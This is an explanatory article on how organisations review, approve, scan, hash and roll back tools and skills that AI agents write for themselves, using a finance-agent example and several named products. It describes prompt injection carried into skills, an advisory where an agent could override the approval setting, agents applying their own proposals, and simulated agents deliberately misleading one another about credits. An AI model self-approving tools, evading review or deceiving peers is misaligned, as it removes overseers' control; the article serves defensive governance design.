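# Reviewing tools that AI agents propose for themselves: approval queues, automatic approval and rejected proposals

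## What it means for an AI agent to propose a tool

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, deciding what to do at each one and using tools to act on other software. A tool is code, or a connection to a service, that the agent can call to do things like fetch an invoice, send an email or run a query. People usually write these tools and decide which agents get them, but some agents can now write their own and ask to add them to their set. A *proposal* is a new or changed tool that an agent has submitted but cannot yet use. Whoever runs the agent has to decide which proposals go live immediately and which wait for a person to review them.

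### How an agent calls a tool

The model only requests operations, and other software carries them out. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes it, a developer gives the model a list of tools and the format of each one's inputs and outputs. The model picks a tool and emits a structured request with its name and arguments. The developer's software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then makes another request or finishes. For a developer's own tool, the model receives the developer's description and the results, but not the code.

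An AI agent proposes a tool when it asks for an addition to the list of tools it can use. Suppose a company has a finance agent that answers billing queries and checks supplier invoices. It starts with three tools, for reading invoices, drafting emails and refunding a single order. When a customer complains of a double charge, the model requests the invoice by number, the company's software fetches it, and the model decides from what it reads whether to draft a reply or request a refund. The agent can act on the outside world only through the tools on its list, which the company controls.

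An agent that can also write and run its own code can execute a script as soon as it has written it, within the limits its environment sets. Approval then determines only whether the script is kept after the task, what passwords and data it gets, and which other agents can use it.

### How an agent comes to write one

An agent usually proposes a tool because its existing tools cannot meet a need or because it has done the same thing many times. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the first case, in which the agent builds a tool by writing new code or by chaining small operations into a larger one. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) gives an example of the second. Staff kept seeing Claude, the company's model, write the same script to apply the house style to slides, so they asked it to save the script as a tool for itself. According to Nous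 Research's *Skills System*, the company's agent Hermes has standing instructions to save a procedure when it has worked out a multi-step job worth repeating or found a way past errors, and also when a user has corrected it.

The next steps are to draft the tool and test it. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account from a working business, Amazon, where an agent diagnoses alarms on warehouse loading docks by following a written procedure with 44 decision points. The agent used to write new code to query the data at each decision point it reached. Now a pipeline turns every decision point into a saved tool beforehand. One model works through three sample cases using the live data, and a second model writes a candidate tool from the record of those attempts. The pipeline then tests the candidate on a set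 of labelled cases, with up to three rounds of diagnosis and repair. In *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026), the agent on the job instead files a creation ticket, and a separate loop builds the tool.

What makes the result a proposal is the request to keep it. Suppose the finance agent makes three:

- A date converter. Supplier invoices write dates in a dozen ways, and the agent has been rewriting the same few lines of code to put them into one format. It asks to keep those lines as a function.
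- A read-only customer lookup. Billing queries often turn on account details that sit in a customer database, which none of the agent's tools can reach. It drafts a connection that fetches a customer's record and cannot alter it.
- A bulk refund tool. A billing fault has charged several hundred customers twice, and the agent has been calling the single-refund tool again and again. It drafts a script that takes a list of orders and refunds them all in one call, with a page of instructions on when to use it.

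### New functions, skills, connections and changes

The date converter is the simplest kind of proposal, a new function. Someone can read its code, and the same input always gives the same output.

A skill is a saved procedure, usually a text file with optional scripts, that an agent loads and follows. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. The agent initially sees only the name and description of each installed skill, and reads the full text when a task seems to call for it. Researchers use the word more loosely. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) lists six things called skills, from code functions to small trained additions to a model's weights. For approval, a skill is another kind of tool, except where the difference between text and code matters.

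The customer lookup is a connection to an outside service. Many agents connect to such services through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a common standard for linking agents to other software. Anthropic uses MCP to provide the connection and skills to provide the knowledge of how to use it. A connection needs credentials, and the outside service can change after someone has approved the connection, even if the agent's own code doesn't change.

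A change to a tool already in use also counts as a new proposal, however small the edit. Hermes can patch or delete a skill as well as create one, and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, lists updates to existing skills separately from new ones. Reviewers can easily approve a change without checking it closely because the tool's name is familiar and they already trust it, but a one-line edit could give the read-only lookup write access.

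### From research projects to products

Three research projects from 2023 established the idea. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an agent that played Minecraft by writing programs. It ran each program in the game, revised it to fix errors, and used a second instance of GPT-4 to check whether the task was done. Programs that passed went into a library for reuse, with no human involved. After four rounds without success, the agent tried another task. *CREATOR* (2023) had a model write a general tool for each problem before applying it to the particular numbers, though according to *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse*, these tools were typically one-off and nobody kept them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, had GPT-4 write a Python function from three worked examples, test it on three more, and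 pass it to the cheaper GPT-3.5 to use. A bad tool in any of these settings could do little harm, perhaps wasting an hour in Minecraft or producing a wrong answer to a logic puzzle.

Work on the subject has since grown very fast. Li's collection of 124 papers on skill libraries that change over time has 2 from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026. In October 2025 Anthropic still described agents that create, edit and evaluate their own skills as something it hoped to enable, but Hermes now creates and edits skills as it works, by default without asking anyone. Gemini CLI's *Auto Memory* describes a more cautious, experimental feature that is off unless the user enables it. The feature reads transcripts of past sessions in the background and drafts skills from procedures that recur. It considers only sessions with at least ten user messages that have been idle for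 three hours, and many runs draft nothing.

Amazon's tools have handled more than 5,000 live alarms and cut the median response time by 42%. On 1,500 historical alarms, they also lowered the agent's error rate from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. These results show why a business would want agents that extend themselves, although this is a fairly limited form of self-extension, since people wrote the underlying procedure and a pipeline made the tools before the agent needed them.

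### Why approving a tool differs from approving an action

A member of staff who confirms a refund can see the customer, the amount and the reason, and the permission ends once the refund is paid. Approving a refund tool permits future refunds, involving customers and amounts that nobody has seen yet.

*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) calls an installed skill a "standing authorization" because it stays in effect until someone removes it, whereas a prompt covers one request. The paper adds a second difference, which arises because skills are written partly in ordinary language. For example, a skill might contain a harmless script that only lists files nobody has updated for a year, along with instructions telling the agent to remove any file that looks unused. The agent decides what "unused" means and may decide differently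 from one run to the next, so the person who installs the skill has authorised a range of actions.

Wen and colleagues built a classroom exercise around this at the University of Washington. Students examined three skills, each with a clean script but a risk hidden in its instructions or settings. One skill saved assignment reminders by adding them to its own instruction file, where they could influence the agent in later sessions. The students needed guidance to look beyond the code and consider what they were authorising the agent to do. With two classes and 11 survey responses, this is closer to a teaching anecdote than a measurement, but any reviewer could use the worksheet question about what would change if someone sent the same instructions once, as a prompt.

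A plain function is more predictable than a skill because its computation stays fixed, but the agent may come to use it in situations the reviewer hadn't considered. For example, a reviewer at the finance company might approve the date converter after trying it on British and German invoices. A year later the company takes on an American supplier, and the unchanged converter reads 03/04/2026 as 3 April when the supplier meant 4 March.

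Mistakes in a tool also last longer. A June 2026 statement from OpenClaw, a personal agent, made the point that a user can ignore one bad answer, but a bad skill can become part of how the agent does its later work. At that time, OpenClaw held drafts for review, according to its *Skill Workshop*. An October 2026 beta retired that mode, according to ClawDocs' *Skill Workshop*, a third-party guide.

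A tool that one agent proposes may also be used by others. The library that one model wrote for Amazon worked for two other models without any rewriting. Hermes can load skills from a folder that several agents share, and it can edit the files there too unless file permissions stop it. So an approval that made sense for one agent can change the behaviour of another whose owner never saw the proposal. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) address this concern in their formal model of how an agent changes itself. For each candidate change, they separate a score for how useful it has looked so far from a condition representing the safety and authorisation evidence needed before the system commits it. They argue that a good score from helping with one task is evidence of usefulness, not permission for wider reuse.

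A saved tool can still be more reliable than code written afresh each time. Amazon's error rate fell largely because fixed tools replaced code that varied from run to run. But a saved tool repeats whatever procedure it contains, right or wrong, so a decision about a tool deserves more care than a decision about a single action.

Approving a tool does not have to mean approving every action an agent takes with it. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) treats these as separate decisions. A skill can state what it needs, and the software that hosts the agent decides which actions to permit for a given user and workspace. The finance company could approve the bulk refund tool and still require a person to confirm each batch. But in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, both coding agents, a skill file can include a field that pre-approves the use of certain tools, so anyone who approves the file without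 reading that field may be approving actions as well.

### Two routes to approval

The decision should depend on the tool's *blast radius*, which is the most damage it could credibly do before someone notices and stops it, and on test evidence that it does its job and nothing else. Both matter because a tool that passes every test can still do great harm in a case the tests didn't cover. The source of the tests matters too. In the system of Cai and colleagues, the model that wrote the tool also wrote its tests. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a freshly generated tool as "often a brittle script". *Held-out tests*, which the proposing agent has not seen and cannot edit, are therefore valuable.

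An organisation can handle a proposal in two ways. *Automatic approval* puts the tool into use if it meets conditions that people have set, without anyone deciding on that particular proposal. Otherwise, the proposal goes into the *review queue*, the list of proposals waiting for a person's decision. The *approval threshold* is the combination of blast radius and test evidence that a proposal must meet to skip the queue.

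The systems described so far mostly treat all proposals alike. Voyager admitted any program that passed its own check, Gemini CLI leaves every draft to the user, and Hermes has a single switch that makes all skill changes wait or none. Sorting proposals by what each could do is less well documented, and the case for it rests more on design reasoning than on published practice. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, comes close to a full sequence. Its starting principle is that generating a skill must not let an agent raise its own powers while running, so each new skill has to declare what it needs, then pass automated code checks and supply tests or equivalent evidence before the system signs and registers it. A fuller path, with both routes in it, looks like this:

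1. The agent submits the proposal, and the system keeps it out of use.
2. The organisation rates its blast radius.
3. The system tests it, including on held-out tests.
4. A rule compares the rating and the test results with the approval threshold, then either approves the proposal automatically or sends it to the review queue.
5. A person approves a queued proposal, asks for changes or rejects it.
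6. After a rejection, the agent may revise the proposal and submit it again, which returns it to step 1.
7. An approved tool starts on *probation*, a period of tighter limits and closer monitoring, and the organisation keeps the means of *rollback*, which restores the version in use before the change.

Amazon's practice covers parts of this process. When monitoring flags a faulty tool, the pipeline builds a new version, which goes live only after it passes the held-out cases and a manual review. Reverting it requires only a configuration change.

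## How a proposed tool is held until someone decides

An agent can use a tool only if the software around it loads that tool, so the simplest way to hold a proposal is to store it somewhere the software doesn't load from. In June 2026, OpenClaw's Skill Workshop, which manages skills the agent writes, did this by saving each draft as PROPOSAL.md, while the agent ran only skills saved as SKILL.md. Gemini CLI, Hermes and a platform called Hermiq also keep drafts apart from live skills, but they differ considerably in what happens by default and in how much checking a draft gets before a person sees it.

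All four systems hold skills for approval, because skills are what their agents write. The same arrangement should work for a function or a connection, though the company would also need to withhold a connection's credentials until someone approves it.

### Gemini CLI, Hermes and Hermiq

Auto Memory, an optional Gemini CLI feature that drafts skills from past sessions, applies nothing without the user's approval. It runs when a new session starts. A lock file prevents two copies of the program from doing the same work at once, and a record of past runs keeps Auto Memory from rereading sessions. An extraction agent reads the transcripts and puts any drafts in an inbox inside the project's folder. This agent can't edit live memory files, settings or credentials. To change an existing skill, it writes a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add. Gemini CLI does a trial run of the patch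 before showing it to the user.

The user gets a message with the number of drafts waiting and opens the inbox with a command. The user can read the full text of a new skill, then discard the skill or promote it, either to the current project or to all of their projects. A promoted skill becomes available in the next session. The user can apply or reject a patch. If the user turns the feature off, the drafts already in the inbox stay there.

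Hermes has a setting called write_approval that makes skill changes wait for the user's approval. It is off by default, but Nous Research suggests it for secure environments and for small models that misjudge what they have learned. It covers new skills, deletions, and edits to supporting files, whether the agent made the change during a conversation or in a background review afterwards. The user can list the waiting changes with a one-line summary of each, view a diff (a line-by-line comparison of the old and new text), and approve or reject them.

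A hurried user could still approve a lot of unread text. Hermes shortens the diff in messaging apps, so anyone reviewing on a phone has to go to the command line or the stored file for the rest, and a single command approves everything waiting. Hermes can also scan the skills an agent writes for dangerous patterns, but this is a separate setting that turning on approval doesn't change.

Hermiq's *Skill learnings and self-improvement* describes a longer sequence for new versions of existing skills. The rationale is that a skill that rewrites itself is a "prompt-injection amplifier". Prompt injection means planting text in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent treats the text as instructions. The damage normally ends with the task, but if the agent copies the planted text into a skill, the text can affect every later task that uses the skill.

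Hermiq collects short observations from runs that loaded a skill. Once three separate runs have confirmed an observation, a daily job adds it to the skill's file of lessons. An observation that explains a failed test goes in without waiting for three runs. A model drafts a new version of the skill when the file reaches 20 entries, when the skill fails a regression test (a check that it still does what it used to do), or when the skill's owner asks. Each skill can have only one open draft, and the live version stays as it is.

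The draft then goes through these checks:

1. **Content scan.** A scanner reads the whole draft, including the lessons file, because the agent will read that as instructions too. If the scanner rates the draft dangerous, Hermiq discards it and nobody can override the decision. If the scanner is unavailable, the draft waits and nobody can review it. Engineers call this failing closed.
2. **Paired comparison.** If the skill has a set of test cases, Hermiq runs the same agent on the same cases with the live version and with the draft. It discards a draft that scores worse. A draft that scores the same or better goes on to a person, and so does one with no test cases, with a label saying that it has no test evidence.
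3. **Human approval.** A person with permission to review drafts sees the two versions side by side, along with the scan result, the test scores and the lessons behind the draft. The person can accept the draft, edit it and then accept it, or reject it.

Because the automated checks run first, reviewers don't spend time on drafts that are dangerous or plainly worse. Hermiq's documentation has no figures for how many drafts each check stops, so it is hard to judge how much time this saves.

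### How OpenClaw moved from review to undo

OpenClaw has used both approaches within a year. In spring 2026 the Skill Workshop was an experimental plugin that users had to enable, and proposals waited for approval by default. OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop plugin*, which came with version 2026.5.7, still lists "pending review" among its features. OpenClaw's spring documentation advised users to review the agent's proposals for a while before letting it write skills automatically. It warned against automatic writing when the agent worked on untrusted input, the workspace contained sensitive procedures, or a broad team shared the skills.

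Under either setting, a scanner quarantined proposals with critical findings, such as text telling the agent to ignore earlier instructions or a command that seemed to send stored secrets over the network. Nobody could apply a quarantined proposal, and recovering meant writing a new one without the unsafe content. Broad delete commands produced only a warning. None of the listed rules concerned payments, so a script like the bulk refund tool would probably have passed.

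OpenClaw's defaults then loosened in stages. Around the end of May, it still showed a confirmation prompt whenever an agent tried to apply or reject a proposal itself. The sample configuration published in June had automatic learning switched off. In August the developers removed what they called "redundant" approval prompts by default, according to the release notes in *v2026.8.1*. In a larger change also announced in the notes, new installations would start in a mode called auto, which let the agent create and update its own skills without asking. Existing users would keep the setting they had chosen.

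The developers gave their reasons for thinking this was safe in the September version of OpenClaw's *Self-learning*. Background learning could use its file tools only in the Workshop folder, so it wouldn't touch skills that people had written or installed elsewhere. It kept the permissions of the conversation it came from, including any rules about approving shell commands (typed commands that run programs or change files). It lost its authority if the user deleted that conversation or changed its permissions. The agent also read the relevant files in full and checked its own changes.

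The limits on folders and permissions are the stronger part of this argument, because they restrict the damage even if the agent has poor judgement. The agent's checks on its own changes are weaker support, since they rely on the same judgement that a reviewer would be there to check. The same document acknowledged that an agent could make an incorrect edit, and it suggested another mode, propose, for users who wanted a person to review every change.

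September's auto mode also applied background edits without creating a proposal, scanning them afterwards or saving the earlier version, so a user needed a backup to reverse one. Repairs that the agent made during a conversation still went through the scanner and kept rollback data, which made them easier to reverse than the background edits, even though the background edits had the least supervision.

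The beta that retired the proposal flow came out on October 15. According to ClawDocs, learned changes then applied immediately, with the previous version saved so that the user could undo each one. The upgrade tool changed propose mode to off, which avoided giving cautious users automatic changes they hadn't asked for, but ClawDocs warned that learning would stop without notice. The tool also moved waiting drafts to an archive without installing them.

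By November, OpenClaw again had a propose mode, still optional, in which background reviews save drafts for the user to apply or discard. By default, drafts are still put to use immediately, but with better protection than in September. OpenClaw now saves the previous version before every change to a learned skill, and a critical scanner finding blocks the write. Propose mode covers only background learning, so the agent can still save or update a skill directly when a user asks it to.

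The November documentation doesn't explain why the proposal flow was retired, or why drafts came back within weeks. Neither the August release notes nor the later documentation reports how often users rejected a proposal or undid a change. The history therefore shows which default the developers came to prefer, but not whether review was catching too little to be worth the trouble.

### Review before use, or immediate use with undo

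The case for immediate use is that most of what an agent learns is minor and useful straight away. If drafts must be reviewed first, an agent that works out how to read an awkward invoice may have to do so again the next day because nobody has opened the inbox. The wait can be long because OpenClaw doesn't announce drafts in propose mode. Once 50 are waiting for one agent, background reviews save no more, and a busy user's agent may end up learning nothing.

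OpenClaw also makes it easy to undo a change. After a background review changes a skill, the program's own chat window shows a row with the skill's name and an Undo button. The user can press the button or type "undo" in the conversation to restore the earlier version. If the review created a new skill, pressing the button archives it. OpenClaw keeps the ten most recent versions of each skill and saves the current one before restoring another, so a user can also reverse a mistaken undo.

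But someone has to notice the problem first. People who talk to OpenClaw through a messaging app aren't told there that a skill has changed unless they turn on notifications, and the changed skill can be in use by the next turn of the conversation. A subtle fault might go unnoticed for months, and if the skill changes often, its last good version could by then no longer be among the ten kept.

Undoing a change, even promptly, restores the tool but doesn't reverse what the agent has already done with it, as the finance agent's three proposals show.

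| Tool | What goes wrong | What undo does | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date converter | It swaps the day and month on American invoices | Future invoices go through the old procedure | Wrong dates already in the accounts, which staff can find and correct |
| Customer lookup | The agent puts one customer's details in a reply to another | The agent loses access to the database | The recipient still has the details |
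| Bulk refund tool | It refunds customers who were charged correctly | The agent goes back to single refunds | The money has left, and the company has to ask for it back |

Undo works well for the date converter because the harm is limited to a bad procedure and some records that the company controls. It can't recover a payment or take back something a customer has already read. A bad skill can also spread before anyone removes it. In the October version that ClawDocs describes, users shared a learned skill with other agents by copying it to a common folder, and restoring the original would leave that copy unchanged. The agent may also have written other skills while following the bad one.

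OpenClaw's argument that a learned skill brings no new permissions only partly applies here. An agent that can't send money won't gain that power from a skill. But the finance agent can already refund single orders, so a skill for refunding every customer who complains would need no further access. ClawDocs recommends checking the saved skills now and then, especially for agents that handle email, money or shell commands. Occasional checks seem too little for an agent that issues refunds, because it could follow a faulty procedure and make many payments between checks.

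The finance company could therefore let the date converter go live at once and rely on undo, while holding the other two tools for review. It should keep earlier versions of all three, since reviewers make mistakes too. OpenClaw's old proposal flow combined review and undo by saving rollback data before it applied an approved change. Hermiq similarly keeps every accepted version in a skill's history.

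### What a proposal should contain

A reviewer needs to know what a tool does, where it came from and what it would replace. OpenClaw's spring proposals recorded the reason for the change, the proposed text, any scan findings and, where available, the agent and conversation behind it. Hermiq requires a link to the full comparison, the scan result, the test scores or a note that there are none, and a summary of the lessons that led to the draft. If any of these is missing, Hermiq treats the request as invalid and no reviewer sees it.

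Neither list includes the permissions the tool needs. That may matter less for a text skill that uses an agent's existing tools, but it matters a great deal for a connection to a customer database. A full proposal would contain:

- **The full source.** This means everything the agent would load or run, including scripts, templates and reference files. OpenClaw's June design showed supporting files alongside the main instructions, and it scanned them too. A reviewer who reads only the instructions for the bulk refund tool would miss the script that sends the money.
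- **The purpose.** The agent should state what the tool is for, when to use it and what task prompted it. "Refund customers affected by the March billing fault" gives a reviewer something to check the code against, which "process refunds" does not.
- **The permissions.** These include the services and data the tool can reach, whether it can change anything there, and whose credentials it uses. For the customer lookup, the reviewer needs to see that the database account itself is read-only, because a promise in the tool's description wouldn't prevent a write.
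- **The test results.** The reviewer needs the failures as well as the passes, and needs to know who wrote the tests. If nobody has tested the tool, the proposal should state that, as Hermiq's label does.
- **The origin.** This is the agent, the conversation and the material the agent was working from. A refund procedure drafted after the agent read a stranger's email deserves a closer look than one drafted from the company's own manual.
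- **The hash of the version it replaces.** A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. It lets the system check that the live tool hasn't changed since the agent started its draft.

The agent can write the purpose and list the permissions it thinks it needs, but the system should fill in the origin, test results and hash from its own records. Otherwise a confused or manipulated agent could misreport its own work, and the reviewer would have no independent record to check against.

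### Tying approval to the exact text

When someone approves a proposal, the approval should cover only the text that person saw. Hashes make this easy to enforce, because changing even one character in a file produces a different hash. Before putting an approved proposal into use, the system should make two comparisons:

- The hash of the proposal now must match the hash of the text the reviewer approved.
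- The hash of the live tool now must match the hash of the version the agent started from.

If either comparison fails, the proposal goes back for review. A new tool has no earlier version, so the second check is instead that no tool of the same name exists.

The first comparison prevents a tool that changed after approval from being installed. Suppose a reviewer approves the bulk refund tool after seeing that it never refunds more than the original charge. Before the company installs it, the agent revises the script to handle partial refunds and accidentally removes that limit. Without the comparison, the company would install a script the reviewer never saw. OpenClaw's August release tied each decision to the revision under review and sent any later revision back. The release notes list this requirement among the bug fixes, so earlier versions presumably let some changed proposals through.

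The second comparison protects work that others do while a proposal waits. Suppose the agent proposes a version of the date converter that can read American invoices. Before anyone approves it, an engineer corrects how the live converter handles two-digit years. If the system then replaces the whole file with the agent's version, the engineer's correction disappears, even though nobody decided to remove it. OpenClaw's *How Skill Workshop works* describes a safeguard from September. An update recorded the hash of the live skill, and OpenClaw marked the proposal stale if that skill changed before anyone applied the update. Hermiq also records which version a draft started from.

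Scan and test results also apply only to the exact text that was checked, so an edit should restart the checks. In Hermiq, any edit to a draft cancels the earlier results and runs the scan and comparison again. This includes edits by the reviewer, whom Hermiq then records as the author. Even a corrected typo should restart the checks, because software can't easily tell a harmless correction from an important one. For example, deleting "not" from "do not refund disputed charges" removes only three letters but reverses the instruction.

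A scanner that checks only the edited lines could miss a malicious instruction if someone added half of it in one edit and the rest in another, with neither half looking suspicious alone. OpenClaw's August release fixed its scanner to detect prompt injection split across several lines of a skill. OpenClaw's proposal flow also reran the scanner just before applying a change, whatever earlier scans had found.

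In OpenClaw's current propose mode, a user can ask the agent to read all the waiting drafts, combine related ones and suggest which changes to keep. The agent asks before saving anything. But the combined text may not match any of the original drafts, so the user should read the final wording as well as the agent's account of it.

A hash covers only the files it's computed from. The code for the customer lookup could stay the same while the database's owner adds a field for bank details, and the agent would then receive information that the reviewer never considered. A skill that tells the agent to follow instructions on a web page has the same weakness, because anyone who can edit the page can change what the agent does. The reviewer can ask for the lookup to return a fixed list of fields and for the skill to use a saved copy of the page.

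### Why the agent must not apply its own proposal

Holding a proposal achieves little if the agent that wrote it can also put it into use. The agent already considered the tool good enough to submit, so its approval adds almost no information. Prompt injection makes this more serious, because a malicious email that leads the agent to write a tool could also lead it to approve that tool.

In OpenClaw 2026.10.4, the last stable release that ClawDocs describes before the proposal flow disappeared, propose mode made background reviews save their changes as proposals. A separate setting controlled whether the agent needed permission to apply them, and by default it didn't. A user who wanted a person to decide had to change both settings. Someone who only turned on propose mode could reasonably have believed that no change would be applied without their approval.

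Requiring approval in the settings may not be enough to hold a proposal. GitLab's *GHSA-cqwv-9qjx-vxw2* (2026), a medium-severity advisory from July, reports that in OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.6 an agent could override the setting that kept proposals waiting for approval.

Software should enforce the separation, because an instruction works only while the agent follows it. OpenClaw's June documentation told agents not to create or change proposal files with shell commands or general file tools. The November version of OpenClaw's *Self-learning* describes a firmer limit on background reviews. The reviewing model can see all the tools from the original conversation, but only the Skill Workshop tool runs. In propose mode, even that tool can only list skills, view them and save drafts. The review can't discard a draft, so it can't remove a proposal before the user has seen it.

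The agent also needs to be unable to change the settings that control review. Gemini CLI's extraction agent meets this condition, since it can't edit settings files. A more general agent that can run shell commands may be able to write straight into the folder of live skills without using the tool that the gate controls. According to ClawDocs, limiting the file tools to the Workshop folder in OpenClaw's October version didn't limit what shell commands could reach.

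The finance company could reasonably give the agent's account permission to write to a proposals folder but only to read the folder of live tools. A separate program, running under an account the agent can't use, would check the reviewer's approval and both hashes before copying a proposal into the live folder. This suggested design isn't a documented system, but it needs only ordinary file permissions. The agent couldn't install a tool by itself, though it could still submit a bad one and a reviewer could approve it by mistake.

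### When other agents decide

A group of agents can also decide whether to accept a proposed tool, instead of the proposing agent or a person. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a simulated town whose AI residents vote on new tools. They ran five versions of the town for 15 days, each starting with ten agents. The agents had more than 120 tools and could write others.

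An agent that wants a new tool submits a proposal at the town hall, where it needs 70% of the vote. If it passes, an administrator, which is also an AI model, checks whether the proposal includes code. If it doesn't, the administrator asks the agent to write it. A separate code review agent must then inspect the code for bugs, security flaws and breaches of the platform's conventions. After a final check, the administrator registers the tool, and every agent can use it at the location named in the proposal.

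Because of this order, agents can vote for a tool based on its description before its code exists, and the author attaches the code later without a second vote. The code reviewer might find that the code is secure and well written, but its listed duties don't include checking that the code does what the voters agreed to. In the finance company, this would be like approving "a tool that refunds overcharged customers" and letting the agent decide afterwards how to identify them.

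A 70% majority may also represent less independent judgement than it seems to. In four of the five towns, every resident ran on the same underlying model, so the voters could easily miss the same problems. Agents might also mislead one another about a tool. When Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' claims against records of their credits, the town's currency, they found agents deliberately pretending to be short of credits in every town that survived.

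The agents vote on whether the tool would help them, but they may not bear the loss if it goes wrong. Billing agents might well support a bulk refund tool because it would save them hundreds of calls, while the company and its customers would bear any loss. Akkil and colleagues built the town to study how groups of agents behave over long periods, so these objections apply only to copying the vote in a business. The mandatory code review would transfer more easily. A company could have a second model inspect each proposal and give its findings to the human reviewer, who would still have to compare the code with the stated purpose.

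## Rating how much damage a tool could do

While a proposal is on hold, the company can rate the tool's blast radius, meaning how much damage it could do. For the rating, the company assumes that something goes wrong, such as a bug in the tool, a careless request from the agent or a malicious email that the agent obeys. The tests address how likely a fault is, and the rating leaves that out, so a well-written tool can still have a large blast radius. A company can base its rating method on both controls in existing products and its own reasoning about what could go wrong.

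### Eight things to look at

| Factor | What to find out | In the finance company |
|---|---|---|
| Data read | Which records the tool can see, and how sensitive they are | The customer lookup might be able to see every customer, even if it fetches one at a time |
| Data changed | What the tool can create, alter or delete | The date converter changes nothing itself, but its output goes into the accounts |
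| Money or messages sent | What can leave the company, and how much at once | The bulk refund tool can pay several hundred people in one call |
| Credentials held | Whose passwords or keys the tool uses, and what else they open | A key for issuing refunds might also allow payments to new bank accounts |
| Network access | Which outside addresses the tool can contact | The date converter needs none |
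| Users and agents sharing it | Who can call the tool, and what other tools they have | A sales agent might use the lookup in ways the finance team never considered |
| Reversibility | How much the company could recover or correct | Staff can fix a date, but can't take back details that a stranger has read |
| Time to detection | Who would notice a fault, and how soon | A customer who gets a refund by mistake has little reason to complain |

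The rater should look for the worst credible event across all eight factors rather than average the factors. The customer lookup could expose every customer's details, but an average would make it look fairly safe because it changes no data and sends no money.

Three grades are probably enough. A tool rates low if the company could cheaply correct any harm it caused, medium if the tool could cause a limited loss that the company couldn't fully reverse, and high if such an irreversible loss could be large or have no clear limit.

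Skills need the same treatment, because the effect of an instruction depends on where the agent keeps it. Chen and colleagues give the example "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more". This instruction affects one task if the agent keeps it in temporary notes. It can affect many later tasks if it is stored as a workflow rule, and it can affect purchases and bookings if it is part of a template for tool requests.

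### Why the rating should come from permissions

The rating should cover everything the surrounding systems would let the tool do, not just what the agent says it is for. Suppose an agent proposes a tool to fetch the record of whichever customer has written in. If the tool's database account can read the whole customer table, a mistyped customer number could bring up someone else's record, and a malicious email could lead the agent to request hundreds of records. If the database releases only records linked to an open billing query, the rating can be lower, even if the tool's code is carelessly written.

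The rater can find the limits on what a tool can do in the database's permissions, the payment service's settings and the network rules for the machine that runs the tool. If the rater can't establish a limit, it is safer to assume there isn't one.

Working out what a tool can do from its text is unreliable. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, searched the text and code of 1,520 public skills for signs of eight abilities, such as reading files or contacting the network. They compared the results for 50 skills with labels from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Average agreement was 0.17, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and agreement on reading files was 0.03. Some errors occurred because the search could match phrases in documentation, such as "no API keys needed". A company that issues the tool's credentials can instead look up what they allow.

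The company should also record the permissions that each rating assumed, and rate the tool again if any of them changes.

### Read, write and delete categories

A simple first step is to sort tools by what they do to data. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a beta feature that does this for agents on the company's software development platform. Read tools only retrieve or display information, write tools create or modify things, and delete tools remove them. By default, agents can use read tools freely, but a user must approve each use of a write or delete tool. Administrators can change this setting for any tool, or block the tool, which hides it from the agent. A project can make its group's rules stricter but can't relax them.

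GitLab applies these categories each time an agent calls a tool, not when deciding whether a proposed tool should go into use. A company could still use them to give a proposed tool a provisional rating. Their main weakness is that each category is very broad. The customer lookup and a tool that displays public exchange rates are both read tools, and the bulk refund tool is in the same category as a tool that adds comments to a support ticket.

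A new tool may also be allowed to run without approval by default. GitLab's standard settings require approval for write tools, but its documentation also says that a tool with no rule at any level defaults to "Always Allow". An administrator should check which default a new tool would get, and preferably set a rule before anyone can use it. If the governance service keeps failing, GitLab gives the agent no tools, which is the safer option.

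### How far to trust tool annotations

The Model Context Protocol has its own labels for tools, called annotations. The program that offers a tool (the server) can attach four yes-or-no hints to it. The software running the agent (the client) can use these to decide, for example, whether to ask for confirmation. The last two columns show how an honest author might fill in the hints.

| Annotation | What it asks | If missing, assume | Customer lookup | Bulk refund tool |
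|---|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Yes | No |
| destructiveHint | If it makes changes, can they destroy something? | Yes | Not applicable | Arguably no |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Yes | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside parties or content? | Yes | No | Yes |

The defaults for missing hints are sensibly cautious, but hints can be misleading even when the author fills them in honestly. The refund tool's author could reasonably mark it non-destructive because it adds a payment and deletes nothing, even though the money is gone. The lookup tool gets the safest value for every hint that applies to it, because none of the hints covers how private the data is. A wrong hint can also cause harm directly. If the agent marked the refund tool as safe to repeat, the client might retry after a lost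 connection and pay everyone twice.

The current Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (July 2026), requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol's C# documentation, *Class ToolAnnotations*, adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers. Model Context Protocol plans to publish the next version of the specification on March 30, 2027.

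The protocol's developers argued over this from the beginning. According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust. They compromised by calling every flag a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. The post acknowledges that a server can claim a tool is read-only and then delete files. To guarantee that a tool can't leak data, it recommends network controls or a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what code can reach.

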